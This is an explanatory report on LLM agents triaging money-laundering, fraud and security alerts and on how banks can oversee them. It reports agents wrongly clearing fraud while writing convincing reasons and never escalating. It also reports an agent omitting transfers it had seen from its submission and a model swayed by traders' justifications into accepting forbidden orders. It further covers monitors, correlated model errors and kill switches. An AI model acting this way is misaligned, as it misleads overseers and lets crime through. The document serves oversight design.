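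Language models get their best results on a narrow task, telling a variant spelling of a company's name from the name of a different company. Allen and Hatfield (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, tested this in the working paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with four candidates: an exact copy, a harmless variant, a near miss and something unrelated. GPT-4o wrote the variants and near misses, and the researchers reviewed them. For "Havin Bank Limited", the variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the near miss was "Haven Banking Co."

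Each model rated all 2,756 pairs of names from 0 to 100. The baseline was standard fuzzy matching, such as counting how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. The large models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro) produced 92% fewer false positives on average and found 11% more true matches than the best fuzzy method did after common abbreviations were cleaned up. Four smaller models found as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

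This is good evidence that language models compare names better than spelling rules do. All eight models are now old, and stronger ones would probably do at least as well. But half of the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas a bank's queue contains almost none, so most of a bank's alerts could still be false after a 92% cut. The test excluded the names of individuals and names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, the most common original languages on the US lists. The models also didn't have to look up a date of birth or decide what to do with a payment.

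The large models were also much slower, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore used fuzzy matching for the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model, which cut the time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Reviewing alerts

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tests a system on a task closer to an analyst's work. Its main dataset has 20,000 synthetic alerts and over 16 million synthetic transactions, generated by a model fitted to confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. The system receives each alert with relevant policies, customer details, transactions and similar past cases. As in the bakery example, it must cite records and list contrary evidence, and ordinary software checks the citations and amounts.

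The full system adds counterfactual checks. It changes or removes a fact that the recommendation supposedly depends on, such as a link to a risky counterparty, then reruns the model to see whether the recommendation and reasons change accordingly.

| Method | Precision of escalations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Model using summary figures for each alert | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Model using the network of payments | 0.46 | 0.71 |
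| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Language model with cited evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the evidence. The language model was slightly better than the network model once it had the evidence, and the counterfactual checks improved it a little more. The share of outputs with inconsistent numbers fell from 11% to 3% over the same steps.

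A recall of 0.75 is still low for an agent that closes cases. If it closed every alert it did not escalate, it would close 50 of the 200 suspicious alerts in the worked example. The study does not name its language models, so nobody can tell how much better newer models would do. Its cases are planted, and no analyst reviewed them for comparison.

Sharma's agent had a harder job and did worse. It reviewed 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, for which a statistical model had given uncertain fraud scores, between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could see the score, the reasons behind it, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It decided 39 of the 60 correctly. Classifying every payment with a score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have got 43 right.

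The agent overruled the score eight times, each time to clear a payment that the score marked as fraud, and was wrong six times. It wrote a coherent explanation every time. It could also have escalated cases to a person but never did. Eight cases are too few to show that the agent was worse than the score, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. Sharma used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that newer ones have far surpassed. But the test's design is worth copying, because a bank that already has a score needs to know whether an agent improves on it.

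The problem persists with newer models. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in late September 2026. Each model saw a marked trade with up to four trades on either side and had to decide whether the marked trade was part of a market manipulation. The test used 900 marked trades, half of them manipulative. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

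The language models scored between 61% and 71%. Hand-written rules scored 70%, and a simple statistical model trained on 900 other labelled trades scored 89%. The comparison favours the trained model, because the language models saw no labelled examples and some of the planted labels depended on facts outside the window of trades. But a bank with years of labelled alerts has the same advantage and good reason to use it.

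Account names that hinted at a trader's role also made the task easier. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with neutral names, F1 fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A benchmark that keeps such names will overstate how well an agent reads transactions.

Another of their experiments tested the effect of explanations, which many case files contain. The models had to decide whether a trading system would accept an order under its rules. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it was given only the rules, the account and the order. When it was also given the trader's justification, it accepted 19. An explicit instruction to check the order against the rules reduced the number to 2. The effect of the justification was clear only for Claude Fable, but a bank can easily test its own agent by adding and removing customers' explanations.

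### Why agents close alerts wrongly

The most detailed evidence on wrongful closures comes from computer security, where analysts also face long queues of mostly harmless alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a company network. Of these alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

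One cause was how agents treated searches that found nothing. An agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. In the bakery example, an agent that looked for supplier payments in the wrong month might conclude that nothing was unusual. A bank can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to list empty searches as gaps and forbidding it to close an alert based only on them.

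Asking the agent to check its own work made it less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision, and another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third decides between them, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same language model, this system missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18% that belonged to the attack.

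The improvement is impressive, but the researchers designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts. The alerts were also easier to separate than they appear. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones in the sample, so escalating everything from those two rules would have caught two more attack alerts than the new system did. The study is therefore more useful for understanding how agents fail than for predicting how well a bank's agent would do.

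### Following stolen money

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 real cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025, with about five million transfer records from the Ethereum blockchain. The agent starts from a few known transfers and must find the others that were part of the laundering. It can look up an account's payments, search for transfers and check whether one currency was exchanged for another. The correct answers come from earlier studies of the same incidents.

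The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra once on each case, with at most 50 rounds of queries. On average, 80.8% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 59.7% of those it should have found. Individual results varied widely around these averages.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
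| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |

In the Bybit case, nearly everything the agent submitted was right, but it stopped long before it had followed most of the money. Recall was below 2% in all three of the largest cases. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only the one it had been given as a starting clue. An investigator who read only the final submission could not tell that the agent had seen the rest.

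Some omissions were minor. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had an amount of zero.

Fu and colleagues also ran three versions of GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, on the Bybit case. All four models had a precision of at least 87%. GPT-6 Astra kept 52% of the relevant transfers it came across, while the older models kept less than 5%. It was no better at searching widely, though, and none of the four came across more than about 2% of the total. OpenAI has since released a stronger version, which may do better, and a higher limit on the number of queries might also help.

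This test starts after the investigator knows that a theft took place, so it measures how well an agent builds a case. An agent could do that well and still be poor at deciding which alerts to close.

### What these studies leave out

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed research up to May 2026 and found 18 relevant sources on fraud and investigations. None reported the system's calibration, the dollar cost per decision or the time per decision. Most gave results on stored data instead of live cases. A bank cannot use these studies to calculate when a review is worth its cost, because the formula needs both the price of a review and the reviewer's two error rates.

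Studies that involve investigators may measure something other than the accuracy of an agent's decisions. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators rated drafts of suspicious activity reports written by an agent. They gave the drafts an average of 70% for completeness and estimated a time saving of 61%. This supports using agents to write drafts that people finish, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose the right cases to report.

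### The missing labels

Banks seldom recheck closed alerts, so they learn when the agent escalates a harmless alert but not when it closes a suspicious one, which is the more dangerous error.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use in which three analysts handled alerts from a new system for finding money mules, people who pass on criminal money through their accounts. The number of alerts per month rose from 211 to 302. The analysts' verdicts can show how many of the 302 were worth raising, but not how many mules the system missed.

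The agent's errors can also enter the training data for the bank's next scoring model, as uneven checks did in the Dutch benefits system. If the agent wrongly closes alerts on shops whose takings are too high for what they pay their suppliers, the new model learns to give such shops low scores, so fewer of them trigger alerts.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the agent reviews real alerts, but its decisions have no effect. Analysts review the same alerts as usual, without seeing the agent's decisions. The bank then has a human decision on every alert the agent would have closed.

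The bank can also test the third premise fairly. Suppose the agent and the analysts disagree on 300 of the 10,000 alerts. An experienced investigator reviews those 300 without knowing who chose which disposition, and finds that the agent caught 15 suspicious alerts that the analysts closed, while the analysts caught 25 that the agent would have closed. The agent therefore missed ten more suspicious alerts than the analysts. The other 9,700 alerts don't affect this difference, because the agent and the analysts were either both right or both wrong on each. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the bank should run the test longer before drawing a conclusion.

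To learn how many suspicious alerts both of them missed, the bank must also check a random sample of the alerts that both closed.

Running the agent on old alerts is quicker, and *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* recommends doing this after tests on synthetic data and before any use with human approval. But the files now contain information that the first analyst could not have known. For example, a later note that the bank closed the account would reveal the answer. The agent's tools must therefore return the records as they stood on the day of the alert.

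### Checking a random sample of closures

A shadow run ends when the agent starts closing alerts for real. From then on, the bank can have a person recheck some of the closed alerts, but it must choose them at random to estimate the agent's error rate. Checking the closures that look most doubtful will find more errors per review, but it gives no estimate of the error rate among the rest.

Suppose the agent closes 8,000 of the 10,000 alerts, and a person reviews 600 of these again and finds no errors. If a share *q* of the closures is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* of them is about (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*, as it does when a bank tunes a rule. For 600 closures, the limit is 0.5% at 95% confidence. That would still allow 40 wrongly closed alerts among the 8,000, which is a fifth of the 200 suspicious ones.

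| Closures checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Suspicious alerts closed | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0.5% | 40 | 20% |
| 600 | 1 | 0.8% | 63 | 32% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.2% | 16 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 8 | 4% |

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank has to check about 3,000 closures and find no errors. For a single batch of 8,000, about 2,500 are enough because they make up a large part of the batch. A smaller sample can easily miss a real problem. If the agent had wrongly closed 20 suspicious alerts, a tenth of all the suspicious ones, a sample of 600 would miss all 20 about one time in five.

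At $5 a review, 3,000 checks cost $15,000. Analysts would have charged $40,000 to review all 8,000 alerts, so the checks use up more than a third of the saving even before the bank pays for the agent. The bank can spread the checks over several months if the agent and the kinds of alert it sees stay the same. If the vendor replaces the language model during that time, the earlier checks apply to an agent that the bank no longer uses.

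All these figures are valid only if the person who checks the closures is always right. If that person overlooks 30% of the agent's errors, finding none in 600 closures is consistent with 57 wrongly closed alerts instead of 40. The bank can estimate the share of errors that the person overlooks by adding test cases with a known answer (seeded cases) to the closures they check.

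## What human supervision of an agent can catch

The fourth premise is that when the agent closes a truly suspicious alert, a supervisor will notice in time to act. Anyone who checks the agent's closures will miss some of its errors, and whether the premise is true depends on how many they miss. The evidence gives little reason to expect someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day to notice in time. But a bank can still measure how often its agent is wrong, notice when its behaviour changes, keep the most dangerous cases away from it, and stop the agent.

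### Approving every closure or rechecking a few

An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each of 10,000 alerts needs about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Approving an agent's recommendations at one minute each takes about 170 hours, or one month. Most of the saving comes from this shorter review time, so it matters a lot what a reviewer can catch in one minute.

Suppose the agent recommends escalating 1,000 alerts and closing 9,000, and ten of the closures are wrong. Analysts investigate the escalated alerts in any case. The bank can have a human in the loop approve each closure, or a human on the loop fully recheck a random sample of closures. The table assumes that a full recheck is always right and that a one-minute check reveals half the errors.

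| Check on the 9,000 closures | Hours | Wrong closures found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on each | 150 | 5 of 10 |
| Twenty minutes on a random 450 | 150 | 0.5 of 10 |
| Twenty minutes on each | 3,000 | 10 of 10 |

With brief approval, a supervisor finds more errors in the same hours than with full rechecks of a random sample, as long as they spot more than one error in twenty. They also find them before the bank releases a payment or closes a file. But the bank can't tell from brief approval how many errors remain. If the supervisor finds five, there may have been five or fifty. When the agent works well, a supervisor who rechecks a random sample will usually find no errors, but the bank can use the result to put an upper limit on the error rate. A bank that wants to correct errors and also know how common they are needs both brief approval and random rechecks.

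### What a person can check in a minute

In the bakery example, a supervisor with one minute could read the agent's form, see that supplier payments had risen by only 14%, and perhaps open one record. The supervisor would not have time to do the calculation that led the analyst to escalate the alert, so they would probably approve the closure.

Some proposals leave even less time. McKinsey proposes that one practitioner supervise 20 or more agents. In SymphonyAI's pilot, 50 agents processed over 300 alerts an hour. At that speed, 20 agents would finish 120 alerts an hour, and one person would have 30 seconds to check each alert.

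*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on how people use automated advice. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone.

A one-minute check suits some alerts much better than others. A supervisor can look at two records and confirm that a customer and a sanctioned person have different dates of birth. But checking whether a market stall accounts for a bakery's cash takes almost as long as reviewing the alert from scratch. A bank could time a few hundred careful approvals of each type of alert and use those times to set the pace.

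### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

The best evidence on what professionals catch at about this speed comes from two experiments with fraud analysts. The experiments are old by AI standards. The analysts saw a statistical model's fraud score and the six features that most influenced it, whereas an agent's supervisor reads a written case.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review 1,300 payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model could not confidently classify any of the payments, and half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation of the score too. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test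 with the same analysts and retailer. This time the fraud rate was kept at its actual 15%, the analysts could escalate payments to a senior colleague, and each condition used 500 payments.

| Experiment and information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues: payment details | 62% | 36% | 60 |
| With score | 51% | 25% | 45 |
| With score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 |
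| Amarasinghe and colleagues: payment details | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| With score | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| With score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |
| With score and irrelevant explanation | 81% | 30% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the analysts' accuracy fell to about 50% with the score, although chance alone would produce a drop that large about 8% of the time. In the repeat, accuracy rose from 77% to 82% with the score, still below the 85% that approving every payment would have achieved.

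Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as three times the value of the sale and a wrongly refused sale as 0.8 times its value. With these weights, an analyst should refuse any payment with more than a 21% chance of fraud. The analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue with payment details alone, 8.9% with the score and 9.7 to 11.6% with explanations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

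The explanations did make the analysts slower and more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27 to 36% with an explanation. The analysts also saw deliberately irrelevant explanations, based on details such as the seconds in a payment's time stamp. They recognised that these were poor, but lost about as much revenue as with real ones.

We can't tell from the two studies whether scores help, because only three analysts took part and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. But the analysts caught less than half of the fraud in every condition of both experiments. The cases were hard, and analysts would do better on ordinary ones. An agent's wrong closures are probably hard cases too, so a supervisor who spots half of them in a minute would be doing well.

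The score also made the analysts less willing to ask for help. They escalated 2.2% of payments when they saw it and 5.9% when they didn't. The researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If a bank's escalation rate falls, the cause may be this effect rather than greater efficiency.

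### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct an error if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens add this extra effort by requiring a written reason to reject but only one click to approve. A bank can ask for a short reason for either decision.

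According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but some remains. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They made their own estimate before seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then switched their judgment to match the AI's. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but overturned 38 correct judgments.

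Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments. The experts must have given in at a higher rate when they were right and the AI was wrong, because the AI was right in many of the other assessments. Time pressure did not make them give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Professionals may resist bad advice better than most test subjects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The other four studies, which found no bias, all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where such experts did show bias, it was much weaker. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having no incentive to check the AI properly. Bank analysts have more at stake than online workers,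 but a supervisor who has to approve 400 closures a day has a similar reason to hurry.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Each wrong rejection of an agent's decision requires a full review. If a supervisor overturns 2% of an agent's 9,000 correct closures, analysts spend about 60 hours reviewing 180 harmless alerts.

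### Errors that almost never appear

When ten of 9,000 closures are wrong, a supervisor who approves one closure a minute comes across an error about once every 15 hours of work, or every two working days.

People are bad at finding things this rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading case files is a different task, so the figures don't carry over directly, but wrong closures in this example are nine times rarer than the rarest tools in that experiment.

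Criminals could deliberately make the problem worse. In a response to a regulatory consultation on AI, Stephen T warned that attackers could generate many harmless-looking requests until reviewers approve them by reflex. A launderer could similarly trigger a series of alerts with innocent explanations before sending the illicit payment. An agent that starts each alert afresh may learn nothing from the earlier ones, but the supervisor remembers that this customer's alerts have always been harmless.

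### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee these systems and argues that such requirements can do harm. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software that it could not otherwise justify, promise that a person will check the results, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

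At Michigan's unemployment agency, 44% of the MiDAS fraud findings in which employees had taken part were still wrong. Someone who knew only that employees were involved might have thought the process was safe.

People sometimes do catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff overruled the wrong scores more often than the correct ones. But they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, while a supervisor who sees only the agent's form has no independent source. The study therefore supports giving supervisors the underlying records and time to read them, but it offers little support for one-minute approvals.

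Another reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. This is often true, but Green doesn't propose removing people. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it, and then to submit this evidence to public review.

Some regulators have also grown wary of relying on a human in the loop alone. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think it is more important that a firm retains overall accountability. Keeping the firm accountable addresses Green's worry about blame falling on junior staff, but not the worry that nobody has tested whether the oversight works. A bank can test this by planting errors and measuring how many its supervisors find.

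### Deferral as an algorithm

Human attention is limited, so a bank has to choose where to spend it. Researchers call one approach learning to defer. For each case *i*, the system estimates what it would cost on average if decider *j* (the machine or a particular analyst) handled it:

> C(*i*, *j*) = P(*j* wrongly holds *i*) × c + P(*j* wrongly releases *i*) × L + r(*j*)

Here c is again the cost of a wrongful hold, L the loss from a missed fraud, and r(*j*) the cost of the decider's time. The system then tries to minimize the total cost by assigning each case to one decider, without giving any analyst more cases than they have time for.

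The workload limits mean that the best analyst for a case shouldn't always get it. Suppose that two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case, with these estimated costs:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $10 | $12 |
| Case 2 | $11 | $40 |

A system that works through the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana, who is slightly better at it, and case 2 to Ben, for a total cost of $50. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana costs $23. Standard optimisation software can find such assignments for thousands of cases at once.

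*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset for testing these methods on fraud. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. The dataset has a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. The researchers produced each decision by taking the correct answer and sometimes reversing it. The chance of a reversal depended on the application's features and often on the score from a fraud model. Some analysts followed that score closely, some used few features, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

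The simplest method in the tests ignored differences between analysts. It rejected the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they ran out of time, and accepted the rest. Two other methods estimated each analyst's chance of error on each application. One assigned applications in order, and the other optimised the assignments for each batch as a whole.

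The study added up each method's errors, counting one missed fraud as much as about 19 wrongly rejected applications, so lower totals are better. The fraud model alone totaled 918. With a mixed team of analysts, the simplest method totaled 746 to 768, depending on workload limits and absences. Methods that estimated each analyst's errors did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. Assigning cases individually helped only when all the analysts were of the same, more predictable type, such as those who followed the model's score.

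Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate individual errors well. A real bank would have the same problem. If ten analysts share 200 suspicious alerts, each sees about 20. An analyst who misses two of those could have a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%. The bank also usually wouldn't know about the two misses.

Raising the share of cases that people could review from 20% to 50% made almost no difference under the simplest method, which suggests that the first reviews bring most of the benefit. Simulated analysts who followed the score closely reduced the cost by about 11%, compared with about 20% for the standard analysts. This is expected, since a reviewer who agrees with the machine corrects fewer of its errors. But because this behaviour was built into the simulation, the result illustrates automation bias and is not evidence of how large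 it is among real analysts.

In a follow-up, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), one model estimates the chance of fraud and another estimates the analysts' errors. The method weighs both estimates by cost and stays within each analyst's workload limit. The paper used the same synthetic applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent.

### When deferred cases have to wait

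A fixed daily limit still doesn't account for alerts waiting in a queue. If an agent defers 60 alerts a day to analysts who can review 50, then 200 are waiting after 20 working days, and a new alert waits four days. *PixSim* (2026) simulates this problem for instant payments, which nobody can recall once they settle. If no analyst reviews an alert before the permitted hold ends, the payment goes through unreviewed. The study also mentions earlier research that models analysts' fatigue.

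*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass cases to experts who have a queue. Each deferral delays the cases behind it, so the downside of asking a person depends on how many cases are already waiting. The system gets feedback on whether a deferral was worthwhile only after the expert finishes the review.

Under such a policy, the agent should defer fewer cases to analysts when the queue is long. This makes economic sense, but a regulator may find it hard to accept, because the agent would close an alert in a busy week that it would have passed to an analyst in a quiet one. This is much like the cap U.S. Bank put on its alerts. To avoid this, a bank could specify cases that always go to a person, however long the queue is, and treat a growing queue as a reason to hire.

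### Blind rechecks and seeded cases

In a blind recheck, an analyst reviews a closed alert from scratch, without seeing the agent's decision or reasons. This removes the advice that causes automation bias. Blind rechecks are too slow for every alert, but the bank can use them for its random sample of closed alerts.

A bank can use seeded cases to measure its supervisors as well as the agent. Suppose it hides 180 deliberately wrong recommendations among the 9,000 that a supervisor has to review, which adds three hours of work. If the supervisor rejects 108 of them, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. Suppose the supervisor also finds six real errors. If real errors are caught at the same rate, there were probably about ten, and about four got through. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors, but the bank could not have made it without the seeded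 cases.

Seeding also raises the error rate the supervisor sees from one in 900 recommendations to about one in 48, which may lead the supervisor to read more carefully. Airports do the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

If the errors in seeded cases are easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high. Reviewers would easily notice an invented customer with no history, so it is better to start from old cases, change the names, and have a language model write a persuasive argument for the wrong disposition. Some seeded cases should leave out a relevant account, because omissions are the hardest errors to see. The bank also has to remove every seeded case before it leads to a hold on a real customer or a report to the authorities.

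### Alarms and limits

A sudden change in the share of alerts the agent closes can reveal a fault before anyone finds a wrong decision. If an agent normally closes 90% of 500 alerts a day, chance alone will rarely move the daily rate outside the range of about 86% to 94%. A failed database connection could easily push it above that range, since agents tend to close alerts when their searches return nothing.

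Smaller faults are easier to detect over several days. If the agent starts closing all ten of the suspicious alerts that arrive each day, the closure rate rises only to about 92%, which looks normal on any single day. In a ten-day average, chance variation shrinks to about 1.3 percentage points either way, so the change stands out. The bank should also track each rule and type of customer separately, because a large error in a small category barely changes the overall rate. An alarm is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the agent is wrong, since customers may have changed their behaviour.

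Limits by amount and type of case restrict the damage from unnoticed errors. A limit on single alerts, like the $25,000 in the bakery example, is easy to get around by keeping each alert small. The bank can add a limit per customer, for instance by not allowing the agent to close a third alert on the same business within six months. A daily limit on closures reduces the number the bank has to reopen if it finds a fault. If the agent closes 450 alerts a day and the bank discovers a fault after ten days, it must reopen 4,500, which would take 1,500 hours at 20 minutes each.

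### The Financial Stability Board and AI that monitors AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators around the world. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguishes meaningful oversight from box-ticking. Oversight is meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft recommends measures such as human approval for agents' transactions above a certain value and periodic spot checks of what agents write. The FSB warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

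The FSB also suggests investigating supervisors who always approve an agent's recommendations without changes. This is sensible when the agent is often wrong. When the agent is usually right, however, careful and careless supervisors both approve nearly everything, and the only way to distinguish them is to plant recommendations known to be wrong among the real ones.

The draft says that monitoring may in some cases need to be continuous or done by AI, although people and firms remain accountable. A second model can reread all 9,000 closures, a volume that would tire a human reviewer. The main objection is that similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose the second model catches 80% of errors in general. It would miss two of the agent's ten wrong closures if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, but eight if it tended to fail on the same cases and caught only 20% of the agent's errors.

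There is good evidence that language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying the monitor from another vendor may not help much. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports a related concern in the draft about whole markets, where shared models could push many institutions to act alike.

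A monitor can also trust what it reads too easily. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that check software for security flaws rely too much on a scanning tool's assurances. A monitor that sees only the agent's write-up is in a similar position.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent can still be useful. In the security study by Tsegai and colleagues, the system that missed far fewer attacks used the same language model for the agent that made the first decision and the agent that challenged it. That result is probably too favourable, but it suggests that a monitor should gather its own evidence and argue against the agent's decision. A bank should then test the monitor on errors that its own agent has made, since the catch rate on other errors is a poor guide to how many of these it will catch.

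The FSB published its final guidance on October 15, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase had argued that firms should focus on being able to trace what an agent did and who approved it, even where the controls resemble those for employees.

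An agent may handle 50 cases well and then fail on one that looks almost the same to a person. Watching it handle those 50 is therefore not enough, though a manager could reasonably expect similar work on the next case from a new employee with the same record. Supervisors need to test the agent across many kinds of case before they extend its authority.

### Stopping the agent and taking over

The FSB's draft describes a range of "kill switches", from shutting an agent down completely to handing its work back to people in stages. To stop a reviewing agent, the bank has to switch off the model, block the agent's login, cancel closures that have not taken effect, send new alerts to people, and list every alert the agent has closed since the fault began. The switch must work whatever the agent does, so it belongs in the ordinary software that grants access to tools.

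A short delay before closures take effect makes this easier. Waiting two days to close a money-laundering alert does little harm, and the bank can cancel the closure if an alarm goes off in the meantime. Payments held for sanctions screening are harder to delay, because customers are waiting for their money. The bank could stop the agent from releasing payments but let it keep gathering evidence for analysts.

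The bank should rehearse stopping the agent on an ordinary working day and time how long it takes. The rehearsal will also show whether the bank still has enough analysts to review every alert by hand. If 10,000 alerts arrive each month, that takes about 22 full-time analysts. A bank that has kept only four can review about 900 of the 5,000 alerts that arrive during a two-week stoppage. The other 4,100 become a backlog, and managers will be tempted to switch the agent back on before anyone has found the fault.

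The bank can reduce this risk by arranging for temporary staff or by deciding in advance which alerts people will review first. The remaining analysts also need practice, since people who only approve an agent's write-ups may forget how to investigate. Each could review some alerts from scratch every week. If the bank draws these at random from the alerts the agent closed and hides the agent's decisions, the reviews can also serve as the blind rechecks.

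## Explaining and reproducing an agent's decision

A bank that finds a fault in its agent has to work out why the agent closed the affected alerts, and an examiner may ask why it closed any particular alert. The first half of the fifth premise, that the firm can explain such decisions, is only partly true for an agent. With good records, a bank can show what the agent read and did. But it often can't get the agent to repeat the decision exactly, and the agent's written reasons may not be the ones that determined the outcome.

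### Four meanings of "explain"

Explaining a decision can mean reproducing it exactly, reconstructing the system's inputs and actions, giving reasons that justify the outcome, or giving the reasons that produced it. Rules, scores and agents differ in which of these they provide.

| | Rule | Score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the decision | Yes, from the archived rule and data | Yes, from the archived model and data | Often, but not reliably |
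| Reconstruct what the system saw and did | Yes | Yes | Only if the bank logged every step |
| Justify the outcome | Only as far as the rule itself is sound | Hardly, since a number is not a reason | Yes, in words that a person can check |
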